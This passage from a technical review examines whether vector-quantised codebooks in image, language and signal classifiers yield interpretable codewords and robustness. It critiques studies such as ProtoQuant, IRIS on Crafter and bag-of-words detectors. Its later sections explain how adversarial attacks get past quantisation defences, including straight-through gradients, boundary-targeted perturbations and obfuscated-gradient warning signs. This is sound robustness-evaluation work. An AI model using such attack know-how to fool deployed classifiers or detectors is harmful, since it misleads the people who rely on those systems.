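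ProtoQuant's lead of 0.01 over ProtoPNet is negligible. The original PIP-Net scores about twice as high, but its feature map is 28×28 instead of 7×7, so it can locate a match more precisely. It also trains its backbone, including a self-supervised stage intended to align the features. With a 7×7 map, its purity dropped to 0.34. The paper's table lists this 7×7 version under frozen backbones, but the text describes its final stage as trainable. The original PIP-Net's score still shows that the photographs and annotations allow much higher purity than ProtoQuant reaches.

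Purity may overstate how consistent a codeword is, because it covers only the ten best matches. The paper's rule of thumb gives 2,000 codewords for this data set, so each codeword would match an average of 142 positions across the 5,794 test images. The other 132 could look quite different from the closest ten.

Purity can also be too strict, because body parts are only one kind of meaning. A codeword that responds to bright red feathers might appear on the head of one species and the wing of another. Its purity would be about 0.5, although anyone looking at the patches could name the feature. In one of the paper's ImageNet examples, the patches closest to a single codeword come from several classes, which Janusz and colleagues interpret as a visual feature shared between classes. Without a measurement of what the patches have in common, the example could equally be evidence of a mixed meaning.

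### Changing the pixels outside the patch

To find out how much ProtoQuant's matches depend on pixels outside the highlighted box, Janusz and colleagues used the benchmark by Sacha and colleagues. It has four measures, and lower is better for all of them:

- Activation change is the relative fall in the prototype's similarity score.
- Location change measures how far the highlighted box shifts.
- Rank change counts how many prototypes from other classes overtake the original one.
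- Accuracy drop is the loss of classification accuracy, in percentage points.

The table gives results for convolutional backbones. It leaves out ProtoTree, whose row in the paper repeats ProtoPNet's figures in every column except location change, probably because of a copying error.

| Network | Activation change | Location change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
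| ProtoPNet | 23.70 | 24.00 | 13.50 | 76.40% | 8.20 |
| TesNet | 3.40 | 16.00 | 2.90 | 81.60% | 5.80 |
| ProtoPool | 11.20 | 31.80 | 4.50 | 80.80% | 4.80 |
| ProtoQuant | 6.80 | 11.72 | 0.34 | 87.92% | 1.73 |

ProtoQuant has the best scores for location, rank and accuracy, but its activation change is twice that of TesNet, a 2021 network with orthogonal prototypes. This contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that ProtoQuant reduces activation change "by several orders of magnitude". Even compared with ProtoPNet, the worst network in the table, the reduction is only 3.5-fold.

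The claim holds up little better for transformers. ProtoQuant's activation change is 0.07, compared with 2.92 for ProtoViT and 0.11 for InfoDisent. That is smaller than ProtoViT's by a factor of about 42, between one and two orders of magnitude, but smaller than InfoDisent's by a factor of only 1.6. ProtoQuant's highlighted box also moves much more on the transformer than InfoDisent's, with a location change of 20.30 compared with 0.37. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate methods of displaying where a prototype matches.

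The rows are also hard to compare because the networks have different backbones. ProtoQuant uses ConvNeXt-Tiny and starts from a much higher accuracy than the others. Janusz and colleagues attribute part of its stability to the pretrained backbone's ability to ignore irrelevant background, but they don't test the same backbone without a codebook, so we don't know how much quantisation contributes. ProtoPNet also derives its similarity scores from distances, whereas ProtoQuant uses a softmax over cosines, so the same relative fall in both scores may reflect different changes in the underlying activation vector.

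FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated images, tests the link between pixels and explanations more directly. It has 50 bird classes, each a combination of a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Because the images are synthetic, researchers can remove one part without changing anything else and check whether the explanation matches the change in the prediction. Janusz and colleagues report a score of 0.73 for ProtoQuant, compared with 0.68 for InfoDisent and 0.48 for ProtoPNet. This is encouraging for the explanations as a whole, but it doesn't show whether any particular codeword stands for a beak.

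### A task with known states

There is no complete list of the features that a network should represent in photographs. Tamkin and colleagues avoided this problem by training a transformer on sequences from their artificial machine with 100 numbered states. The transformer receives each state as two digits, so it has to learn that a 4 followed by a 0 means state 40.

Some codewords in the feedforward blocks appear on the second digit of particular states. One, for example, appears on the 0 of state 40. If each appearance is treated as a guess that the machine is in the corresponding state, these codewords have an average precision of 97.1%. The best single neurons for the same states, with thresholds set to match the codewords' recall, have an average precision of 70.5%.

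This is the strongest evidence that codewords can have clear meanings, because the correct answers are known and the comparison holds recall constant. Besides codewords for the 100 states, Tamkin and colleagues found codewords for combinations of a state and the digit that follows it, of which 686 are possible. Each feedforward block has only 128 neurons, too few for every feature to have its own.

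The precision figures cover only the codewords that Tamkin and colleagues had already identified as state codewords. Other codewords followed no pattern they could discern. Most of the 10,000 codewords in each codebook never appeared in the evaluation data; between 11 and 1,027 appeared from each of the four feedforward codebooks. A single neuron is also a weak baseline, because a classifier that combined all 128 neurons might identify the states just as well. In that case, the codebook would make the information easier to find without adding any.

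In the previous section's swapping experiment, the replacement codewords also had the effect one would expect from their names, shifting the network's output towards the new state.

Tamkin and colleagues obtained similar results with ordinary text. They picked out codewords that seemed to represent a topic and forced the network to use them while generating text. This raised the share of children's stories that mentioned a dragon from 2.5% to 65%. In a model trained on Wikipedia articles, activating 18 football codewords raised mentions of football from 7.5% to 47.5%. When a football codeword replaced all the selected codewords in its codebook, the figure was 95%.

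These tests come close to showing that people can use codewords to predict a network's behaviour, but the people were the researchers themselves, and they chose the codewords. Tamkin and colleagues tested transformers that process text and did not study images or convolutional networks. The artificial task also suits a codebook unusually well because the machine is always in exactly one discrete state, while a visual feature such as a wing can be partly visible, blurred or halfway between two shapes.

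Even in this favourable setting, the codewords' meanings became less clear in later layers. The proportion of codewords tied to a single state fell from one feedforward block to the next. States that shared a codeword tended to have similar probabilities for the next token, so the later codewords seem to group inputs by what the network should predict rather than by what the inputs are.

Codewords in the language models sometimes appeared on unexpected words. One codeword for fighting and violence appeared on "the" but not on the neighbouring word "quarrel". Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information at nearby words and retrieves it through attention. In deep convolutional networks, large receptive fields can similarly cause a codeword to appear away from the feature it represents.

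### Inconsistent codewords in a game-playing agent

The strongest evidence that codewords lack clear meanings comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) examines IRIS, an agent that plays Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. A convolutional encoder turns each game image into a grid of activation vectors, and the codebook replaces each vector with one of 512 codewords. A decoder rebuilds the image from the codewords, and a transformer predicts how the game will continue.

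Eaton and colleagues let the trained agent play 714 episodes, which gave 127,434 steps. They then measured the consistency of each codeword:

1. Mask all the other codewords and use Grad-CAM, a method that computes heat maps from activations and gradients, to find the image regions connected with this one.
2. Cut out the highlighted regions, ignoring very small ones.
3. Pass each crop through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and record the vector from its last hidden layer.
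4. Compute the average cosine similarity between these vectors and their mean.

If a codeword always highlights water, the vectors of its crops should have a high average similarity. Eaton and colleagues used random crops as a baseline, and most codewords scored only slightly higher, which suggests that at most a handful had a consistent meaning.

The crops gave the same impression. A few codewords mostly highlighted grass, stone or water, and one highlighted the numbers in the player's inventory, but even the better ones had exceptions. Most codewords highlighted a wide variety of things. Some of the ten most consistent codewords with at least 500 crops had separate clusters, as if one codeword had several meanings.

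Meaning might instead lie in combinations of codewords. Eaton and colleagues looked for pairs that often occur together, and the crops for the two most frequent pairs were extremely consistent. But each pair occurred in only about 0.1% of game images, and one pair appeared only in a single episode, where consecutive images are nearly identical. Eaton and colleagues conclude that discrete codewords are not enough for interpretability and suspect that training must also align them with meaningful objects. PIP-Net's high purity is consistent with this, since PIP-Net has no codebook but trains its features to align.

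The measurement has weaknesses. Eaton and colleagues discarded the roughly 90% of heat maps that were entirely zero, so the results describe only about a tenth of the codewords' appearances. They applied Grad-CAM to the decoder's inputs, where the gradients would normally measure a codeword's effect on the rebuilt image, but they describe the heat maps as showing what led to the codeword's selection. The ResNet-50 was trained on photographs, so it may not detect what small crops of a blocky game have in common.

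Another flaw is that each crop is compared with a mean vector that includes it, which inflates the similarity scores. A codeword with only one crop always scores 1, and rare codewords have an advantage over common ones. Even so, most codewords scored close to the random baseline.

### Does the criticism apply to classifiers?

The inconsistent codewords of one agent in one game show that quantisation does not always produce meaningful codewords, but a classifier's codewords could still be meaningful. It therefore matters why the agent's codewords were inconsistent, and Eaton and colleagues give two reasons.

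First, the encoder is deep enough that every activation vector depends on the whole image. This is true of the running example and of a standard ResNet-50, but not of a network with small receptive fields, such as a BagNet.

The other reason is that the agent must rebuild the entire image from a combination of codewords, so it doesn't need a separate codeword for each object. A classifier doesn't have to rebuild the image, so it can ignore details that are irrelevant to the class. This could free codewords for more useful distinctions, but the standard losses still don't reward a codeword for having one recognisable meaning.

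Average pooling followed by a linear layer may even encourage codewords that people can't name. All positions with the same codeword contribute equally to each logit. The classification loss therefore discourages giving the same codeword to regions that are evidence for different classes, but it doesn't penalise using one codeword for both a gull's beak and a patch of open sea, since both are evidence for a gull. Such a codeword would have a consistent effect on the prediction but no single visual meaning. The shared codewords in later layers of the transformer by Tamkin and colleagues fit this pattern, but neither Tamkin and colleagues nor Eaton and colleagues tested for it in an image classifier.

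ProtoQuant's purity is the closest available check. By this measure, its codewords seem more consistent than random patches but far less consistent than the best state codewords in the artificial task. ProtoQuant learns its codebook from a frozen backbone's activation vectors, without class labels, so its codewords may behave differently from those trained together with a classifier.

### What people can recognise

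Few researchers have asked people to judge explanations based on codewords. *Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization* reports the most extensive user studies. For the ImageNet photographs, 23 participants rated explanations from one to five. The masks produced from codewords averaged 3.63, compared with 2.53 for Grad-CAM.

Participants preferred the codeword masks but did not identify the class more accurately with them. When they tried to name the class from the explanation alone, they were right 86.1% of the time with the codeword masks and 88.0% with Grad-CAM. If all 23 participants judged one image from each of the ten classes, there were 230 answers per method, and a difference of 1.9 points could easily be due to chance. The paper suggests that its masks made the task harder because they remove more of the background, which gives clues about the class.

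Other participants rated explanations for deliberately confusing images, such as two overlapping handwritten digits. The codeword method received the highest average rating in all six comparisons. For overlapping digits, it scored about 4.0 in two sets of images, and no rival scored above 2.4. For drawings overlaid at equal strength, codewords scored 2.6 and LIME, an older method that highlights influential regions, scored 2.35. Those ratings varied so much that the difference means little.

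Participants in these studies never saw an individual codeword, only masks decoded from a whole grid of them. For photographs, the decoder learns from outlines produced by a segmentation network, so participants may have recognised an object by its clean outline even if every codeword behind it was meaningless. Naming the object in a mask is also a different task from predicting the classifier's output, especially when that output is wrong.

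The paper also tests whether the highlighted content affects the classifier's prediction, by subtracting the explanation from the image and measuring the fall in the predicted class's probability. The average fall was 0.588 for handwritten digits, 0.773 for clothing and 0.675 for simple drawings, larger than for any of the four rival methods. In these simple black-and-white images, the explanation often contains most of the object, so removing it should reduce the probability whether or not the individual codewords are meaningful.

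In *Seeing through bag-of-visual-word glasses*, Freytag, Rühle and colleagues (2014) tested how much people can recognise after quantisation. They divided photographs of 15 kinds of scene into overlapping patches and described each patch by the directions of its edges. They replaced each description with its nearest codeword, drew the image patch that best matched that codeword, and combined the patches into a new image. Twenty people, most of them the researchers' colleagues, then tried to identify the scene.

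People recognised images rebuilt from codewords more accurately as the codebook grew from 32 to 2,048 codewords. At every size, they did worse than a program that received only the codeword counts, without their positions. They also did worse than the program with images rebuilt from unquantised descriptions, so the hand-designed edge descriptions caused part of the difficulty. People did better than the program only when they saw the original photographs.

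These results suggest that a list of codewords short enough to inspect may lack the detail people need to recognise an image. They also show that a codebook can retain enough information for a classifier to label an image but too little for a person to recognise it. Freytag and colleagues did not use a neural network, and they caution that their participants were not representative. Like the decoder test by Suzuki and colleagues, their experiment measures how much information whole images retain, not whether each codeword has one meaning.

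### Overlap with attention maps

*Learnable Visual Words for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Xiao, Ding and Liu, 2022) proposes a numerical measure that needs no participants. Its network learns five "visual words" per class, but every class can use all the words. Every ten epochs, the network replaces each word with the closest activation vector from the training images, so each word corresponds to a real image region. It bases its prediction on each word's highest similarity to any position, so the words are graded prototypes rather than hard codewords.

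The measure compares two heat maps of the same image. One comes from Grad-CAM applied to an ordinary ResNet-34, and the other combines the ten visual words with the strongest matches. For each map, Xiao and colleagues keep the half of the image with the highest values, then calculate

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both halves}}{\text{area in at least one half}} .$$

A score of 1 means the two heat maps agree completely. On six data sets, the visual words scored between 0.65 and 0.81, while ProtoPNet scored between 0.22 and 0.43. But the training loss of Xiao and colleagues directly penalises differences between the two maps, so the result mainly shows that the network learned what it was trained to do. Without this penalty, the scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.37. Two unrelated maps would score about 0.33, because they would share a quarter of the image and together cover three quarters.

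A high overlap shows that the visual words match in the same places that the ordinary classifier relies on, but not what they represent there. The ordinary ResNet-34 was also more accurate on five of the six data sets, by 2.8 to 6.4 percentage points, so the network with visual words doesn't reproduce its decisions exactly.

The examples are easier to interpret than the scores. For a photograph of a Greek salad, Xiao and colleagues describe three of the matching words as cheese crumbs, tomatoes and green vegetables, while the rival methods highlighted the edge of the plate. They call the plate prototypes meaningless or irrelevant, but acknowledge that they might help classify the image. If a classifier relies on plates, an explanation that shows only tomatoes is easier to understand but less accurate.

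### Sparse dictionaries as an alternative

A sparse autoencoder also learns a long list of vectors, but it can use several at one position and give each a different strength. It approximates an activation vector $z$ as

$$z \approx b + \sum_m s_m d_m ,$$

where $d_m$ is a learned vector, usually called a feature, $s_m$ is its strength and $b$ is a constant vector. The strengths can't be negative, and a training penalty pushes most of them towards zero. A codebook with hard assignment is the special case in which one strength is 1, the rest are 0 and there is no constant.

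Combining features should make it easier for each one to have a single meaning. To distinguish ten bird parts in ten colours, a layer with hard assignment needs 100 codewords, such as "red wing" and "blue wing". A sparse dictionary could use 20 features, one for each part and one for each colour. However, the feature strengths are continuous, so the layer no longer has a finite list of states.

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on a ConvNeXt-Tiny that recognises 70 families of aircraft. The activation vectors came from just before average pooling, the same place as in ProtoQuant. The dictionary reproduced 99.8% of their variance.

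Sharma selected eight features that looked interpretable and examined the 50 patches where each was strongest. None had a perfectly clean meaning. One appeared mostly on the rear landing gear but also near the engines. All 50 of its patches came from Boeing 737s, so it could mean "landing gear", "Boeing 737" or a mixture of both. A codeword in a layer close to the class scores could be ambiguous in the same way.

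To test whether the highlighted regions affect the predictions, Sharma blurred the patch with the strongest response and its neighbours, up to nine of the 49 positions. This changed 22.0% of predictions, while blurring a random region changed 4.5%. Setting the feature's strength to zero everywhere in the feature map changed no predictions. The feature helped locate important evidence, but the classifier did not depend on that feature alone.

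The random controls are fairly weak. A random region may miss the distinctive parts of the aircraft, so the blurring test doesn't show that the named part in particular mattered. A randomly chosen feature is usually inactive, so suppressing it should have almost no effect. Sharma also notes that eight hand-picked features may not represent the whole dictionary.

It is unclear whether sparse features or codewords are easier to name. Sharma did not train a codebook on the aircraft activations, and Janusz and colleagues did not train a sparse autoencoder on the bird activations. Both studies used the last feature map of a ConvNeXt-Tiny, so it would be straightforward to compare the two methods directly on CUB-200 with the same part annotations.

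## When does a change in the image change the codewords?

A codeword is a useful label for an image region only if it stays the same under changes that a person would ignore, such as faint noise. Under the nearest-codeword rule, an activation vector keeps its codeword as long as it stays inside the same Voronoi cell. Whether a change in the image alters the index map therefore depends on how far the vector is from the edge of its cell and how far the backbone moves it when the pixels change.

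### The distance to a boundary

Suppose the layer has assigned $z$ to codeword $e_i$. It will switch to $e_j$ when $e_j$ becomes the closer of the two, so the quantity to watch is the difference between the squared distances:

$$\lVert z - e_j \rVert^2 - \lVert z - e_i \rVert^2 = \lVert e_j \rVert^2 - \lVert e_i \rVert^2 - 2\, z \cdot (e_j - e_i).$$

The term $\lVert z \rVert^2$ cancels, which leaves a linear function of $z$. The shortest way to the boundary runs parallel to the line from $e_i$ to $e_j$, and each unit of movement in that direction lowers the difference by $2 \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert$. The difference reaches zero after a distance of

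$$m_{ij} = \frac{\lVert z - e_j \rVert^2 - \lVert z - e_i \rVert^2}{2\,\lVert e_i - e_j \rVert}.$$

The vector $z = (1, 0.9)$ is assigned to codeword (1, 0). Its distance to the boundary with codeword (0, 1) is $(1.01 - 0.81)/(2 \times 1.414)$, or about 0.071, and the nearest point on that boundary is (0.95, 0.95). The boundary with the third codeword, (3, 3), is 1.05 away. The smallest of these distances is the margin of $z$, and no shift shorter than the margin can change the codeword. A longer shift may change it, but does not always. For example, moving $z$ to (0.5, 0.4) is a shift ten times as long as the margin, but $z$ keeps codeword (1, 0) because it moves parallel to the nearest boundary.

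### Absorbed and magnified changes

The quantised output does not change while $z$ stays inside its cell. If $z$ moves to (0.951, 0.949), the head still receives (1, 0). If $z$ moves slightly further, to (0.949, 0.951), the head receives (0, 1). The output changes by 1.41, about twenty times the total distance $z$ moved.

The two effects can cancel when averaged over many vectors. Suppose the activation vectors have one channel, their values are evenly spread, and the codewords lie 1 unit apart. Shifting every value by 0.01 moves 1% of them across a boundary, and each of their outputs changes by 1. The average change is still 0.01, the same as without a codebook, but it comes entirely from that 1%. If the codewords are 0.1 apart, the same shift changes the codeword for 10% of the values, and each of their outputs changes by 0.1. A larger codebook therefore makes changes of codeword more frequent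 but smaller.

Quantisation reduces the average disturbance only if few vectors lie near a boundary. The commitment loss helps by pulling activation vectors towards their codewords. In the example with a spacing of 1, if training kept every value within 0.4 of its codeword, no shift below 0.1 would change the codeword. *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (2026) proves a similar result for search engines that compare compressed vectors. The probability that an error reverses a comparison is at most the probability that the comparison is close plus the probability that the error is large.

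Adding a codeword to an existing codebook shrinks the neighbouring cells and never enlarges any, but it can still increase a particular vector's margin. For example, a fourth codeword at (1, 0.8) would become the nearest to $z$ and raise its margin from 0.071 to 0.49. When the vectors vary in many directions, cells shrink slowly as codewords are added, because halving the spacing in $d$ independent directions requires $2^d$ times as many codewords.

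A new codeword at one position rarely changes the prediction, because average pooling dilutes its effect. In the earlier horse example, replacing codeword 3 with codeword 2 at one of the 64 positions lowers the lead of "horse" over "deer" from 1 to 0.94. The index map can therefore be less stable than the prediction it is used to explain. Two nearly identical photographs may both be classified as horses but have different index maps, and a person reading the maps would see different evidence even though the classifier's scores hardly changed.

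### From activation vectors to pixels

A margin of 0.071 is neither large nor small until one knows how strongly the backbone responds to the image. Let $J$ be the matrix of the backbone's derivatives, which gives the change in each channel of $z$ for a small change in each pixel value, and let $u$ be the direction from $e_i$ to $e_j$, scaled to length one. The smallest image change that reaches the boundary then has a length of approximately

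$$\lVert \delta \rVert \approx \frac{m_{ij}}{\lVert J^\top u \rVert}.$$

An image change of length 0.007 is enough to change the codeword if the sensitivity $\lVert J^\top u \rVert$ is 10, but the length must be 0.7 if the sensitivity is 0.1. Multiplying all activation vectors and codewords by ten would raise both the margin and the sensitivity tenfold without changing the network's stability, so margins alone can't be used to compare the stability of different networks.

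Many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by changing each colour value by up to 0.031 on a scale from zero to one, which is hard to see. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the change can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.7. If every value had equal influence, a sensitivity of only 0.04 would be enough for a change of that length to carry $z$ across the boundary.

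Random noise is much less effective at switching codewords than a change chosen to reach a boundary. In 128 channels, a random shift of length $r$ typically moves a vector only about $0.09r$ towards any given codeword, so it would need a length of about 0.8 to cover a margin of 0.071. With 255 other codewords, some boundary may be easier to reach, but a layer that withstands a good deal of noise can still fail against a deliberate change. The spatial-misalignment scores for ProtoQuant involve deliberate changes, but they measure graded similarities, not switches between hard codewords.

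Some defences quantise the input before the network receives it. *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization* (Dong and Mao, 2023) replaces the patches of each image with cluster centres, and *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) quantises every number that a game-playing or simulated robot agent observes. In both, fewer codewords gave more protection but worse ordinary performance. The margins in these defences are distances between input values, so they are directly comparable with the permitted change. An internal codebook receives the disturbance only after the backbone has stretched or shrunk it, so results for one kind of quantiser need not hold for the other.

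### Why a failed attack proves little

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The standard attacks follow a gradient, as training does, but they adjust the pixels and keep the weights fixed. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and trims the result after each one so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than a set limit.

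The zero gradient of hard assignment hinders training and also leaves both attacks without a direction to follow. In the example, a shift of 0.071 would replace the whole vector, but an attack that relies on the exact gradient would never leave (1, 0.9). A researcher who ran this attack would report that the classifier is robust, even though the damaging image is close by.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on missing, random or otherwise unusable gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially, while keeping image changes within the limits set in the original papers. For layers without a derivative, their method uses the real layer in the forward pass and a smooth approximation in the backward pass. The straight-through estimator is the simplest case of this method, so anyone who has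 trained a codebook layer with it can also use it to attack that layer.

Another possible attack uses the boundary formula to avoid the quantiser. The difference between the two squared distances changes smoothly with $z$, so an attacker can pick a target codeword and backpropagate the gradient of that difference through the backbone to the pixels.

A discontinuity can make a network look more robust than it is. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) proposed a related defence that keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. They chose it because its jumps block gradient-based searches for adversarial examples. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) points out that small input changes then cause large jumps in the predictions. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), later attacks exposed the network's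 vulnerability by running PGD for 400 steps and averaging several estimates of the gradient. Luu and colleagues nevertheless count the missing derivative as an advantage of quantising the input.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of hidden gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a repeated one.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients do better than attacks with access.
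- Attacks with no limit on the image change still fail on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the limit on the image change does not raise the success rate.

A defence that shows none of the signs may still obfuscate its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns against treating the list as a conclusive test.

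### Codewords with pictures

*Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) is the most detailed study of codewords and manipulated photographs. Its convolutional classifier is a soft version of the visual bag of words (BoW). The linear layer receives each codeword's average softmax weight over the image instead of its count.

Each codeword comes with a picture, which they produce in four steps:

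1. Train an ordinary classifier, and separately train an image generator on the same photographs.
2. Average the activation vectors of each training image, and cluster these averages separately for each class.
3. For each cluster centre, search for a generated image whose own average is as close as possible to the centre.
4. Use that generated image's average as the codeword, and the image as its picture.

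The picture matches the codeword exactly because the codeword is computed from it. Accuracy barely changes. It was 87.95% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.54% for the ordinary network, and fell by 0.1 to 0.6 points on three simpler data sets. But the codewords describe whole images of one class, such as a red car seen from the side, rather than parts that several classes might share, so looking up the strongest codeword mostly shows the viewer an example of the predicted class.

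Nakka and Salzmann use this to detect manipulation. If someone alters a photograph of a ship so that the network predicts "dog", the picture for the strongest codeword should show a dog, while the photograph still looks like a ship. A second network computes a vector for the photograph and another for the picture. It is trained to place the two vectors close together for matching pairs and at least 1 unit apart for mismatched ones. The detector flags a photograph when the two vectors are too far apart.

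On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was between 96.4% and 99.97% for four attacks. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random manipulated image as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. LID, an earlier detector that examines the distances between neighbouring activation vectors, scored between 82.8% and 93.2%. LID is a weak benchmark against a determined attacker, since Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy under LID to 5%.

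The detector also worked on attacks it had not been trained on, though less well than the paper's phrase "virtually unaffected" implies. After training on one repeated attack, it scored 86.9% for FGSM on CIFAR-10, down from 99.97%. It also detected images from unfamiliar sources. It separated CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers with a score of 97.3% when used with a house-number classifier, compared with 87.4% for a method based on the classifier's confidence.

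These scores exclude images that the ordinary network misclassified without any manipulation, about 12% of CIFAR-10. For these images, the codeword's picture usually differs from the photograph too, so in practice the detector would also flag many ordinary misclassifications. A random training photograph of the predicted class might work as well as the codeword's picture, but the paper does not test this, so it is unclear how much the codebook contributes.

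### Attacks on the bag-of-words network

Nakka and Salzmann also conclude that their classifier is more robust than an ordinary one, but their results contradict this. They attacked their classifier directly, using its gradients, and indirectly, using adversarial examples created for the ordinary network. BIM applies FGSM repeatedly, and CW searches for a small change that causes an error. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

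| Data set | FGSM, direct | BIM, direct | BIM, transferred | CW, direct | CW, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 39.2% | 24.0% | 100% | 3.9% | 31.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 57.8% | 32.0% | 100% | 66.8% | 49.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 73.4% | 72.2% | 100% | 86.4% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60.7% | 93.9% | 97.2% | 99.99% | 76.9% |

Two of the warning signs are present. On the digit and clothing data sets, one step of FGSM succeeds much more often than the repeated attack. Transferred attacks, which never use the bag-of-words network's gradients, beat direct ones in 12 of the 16 comparisons in the full results. An attacker can choose the better method, and on every data set at least one attack succeeds 100% or nearly 100% of the time.

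The sharpness of the soft assignment could explain the missing gradients. Nakka and Salzmann multiply the squared distances by 100. For $z = (1, 0.9)$, this gives codeword (0, 1) a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, and the gradient towards it is similarly tiny. In their experiments, the direct CW attack changed the digits by an average length of 0.04, compared with 1.55 for the ordinary network, which would be consistent with the attack having no usable gradient for most images.

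The detector did better than the classifier, but only against attackers with limited knowledge. In one test, the attacker knew the detection strategy and tried to cause an error while keeping the codeword weights close to those of the original image. Detection stayed above 96%. However, the prediction depends only on the codeword weights, so these two aims conflict, and a well-informed attacker would choose a different attack. When the attacker had full access and made the image resemble the codeword's picture by the detector's own measure, the CW attack fooled the detector every time on digits and clothing.

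Training the detector on such attacks cut the success rate to 8.0% for digits and 27.2% for clothing. The paper reports no such results for CIFAR-10. The second stage of the attack has no term to keep the classifier's answer wrong, so an attack optimised for both goals at once might have a higher or lower success rate.

### A quantised classifier for radio signals

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, report the strongest apparent benefit of an internal codebook. Their network classifies radio signals, not photographs, and must identify which of six methods a transmitter used to encode data in a radio wave. Convolutional layers turn each signal into 64 vectors of 512 numbers, and the codebook layer replaces each vector with one of 128 codewords.

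Without an attack, the quantised classifier was 99.47% accurate, compared with 100% for the same design without the codebook. Under PGD with a limit of 0.1 per value, the quantised classifier was still about 90% accurate, while the ordinary classifier fell to about 33%. The ordinary classifier was slightly more accurate when the changes were very small.

The layer chooses codewords at random, with nearer ones more likely, so an attacker must deal with a discrete choice that has no derivative and a gradient that differs from one run to the next. Athalye and colleagues recommend averaging the gradient over many random draws in such cases. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic do not say how their attacks pass a gradient through the quantiser or whether they average over the draws, and they report no gradient-free attacks. The gap between 90% and 33% could therefore reflect real robustness, an attack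 that used poor gradient information, or some of both. The codebook may also not account for the whole gap, because the training loss encourages even use of the codewords and the ordinary classifier has no comparable term.

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic measure whether the codewords themselves change, which the other studies do not. For each signal, they count the codeword numbers that appear only after the attack. They divide this count by the number that would differ between two random draws for the same unaltered signal, so a value near 1 means that the attack changed the set no more than chance does. The codewords in the classifier shifted less than those in a VQ-VAE that cleaned up signals before an ordinary classifier received them, but the VQ-VAE gave slightly higher accuracy under attack. The measure ignores position, so swapping two codewords does not affect it.

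### Attacks without gradients

Attacks that use only a network's outputs avoid the problem of hidden gradients. *Cracks in Embeddings* applies two of them to chest X-ray classifiers. One tries random changes to estimate which direction does the most damage, and the other starts with a change large enough to alter the prediction, then gradually shrinks that change. The study also adds noise and shifts the brightness and contrast. Its four encoders are transformers with frozen weights, and the versions with and without a 128-codeword codebook differ only in the layers after the encoder.

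The table gives the average AUROC for 14 diseases, where 0.5 is chance. The "distorted" columns average the five tests at their strongest settings.

| Encoder | No codebook, clean | No codebook, distorted | Codebook, clean | Codebook, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXWorld | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| X-WIN | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| RadJEPA | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| I-JEPA | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

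Scores fell by 9% to 21% with the codebook and by 3% to 11% without it. The random-direction attack lowered the scores of three of the encoders by 0.06 to 0.09 with a codebook and had no measurable effect on them without one. This would be expected if small disturbances were pushing vectors across the boundaries between codewords.

However, the comparison cannot establish that cause. The codebook version also keeps a grid of positions and adds a convolution, and the study does not test these changes without quantisation. The residual connection also lets disturbances bypass the codebook and reach the classifier. The codebook version was scored on 3,000 images, and the version without it on 1,000. With CheXWorld, the codebook version still scored higher after distortion because it started from a much higher score.

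*Cracks in Embeddings* trained the codebook only on clean images, whereas Yang and colleagues included corrupted photographs in training. The distorted X-rays were also not tailored to the version with the codebook, so an attack aimed at the codebook's cell boundaries could lower the scores further.
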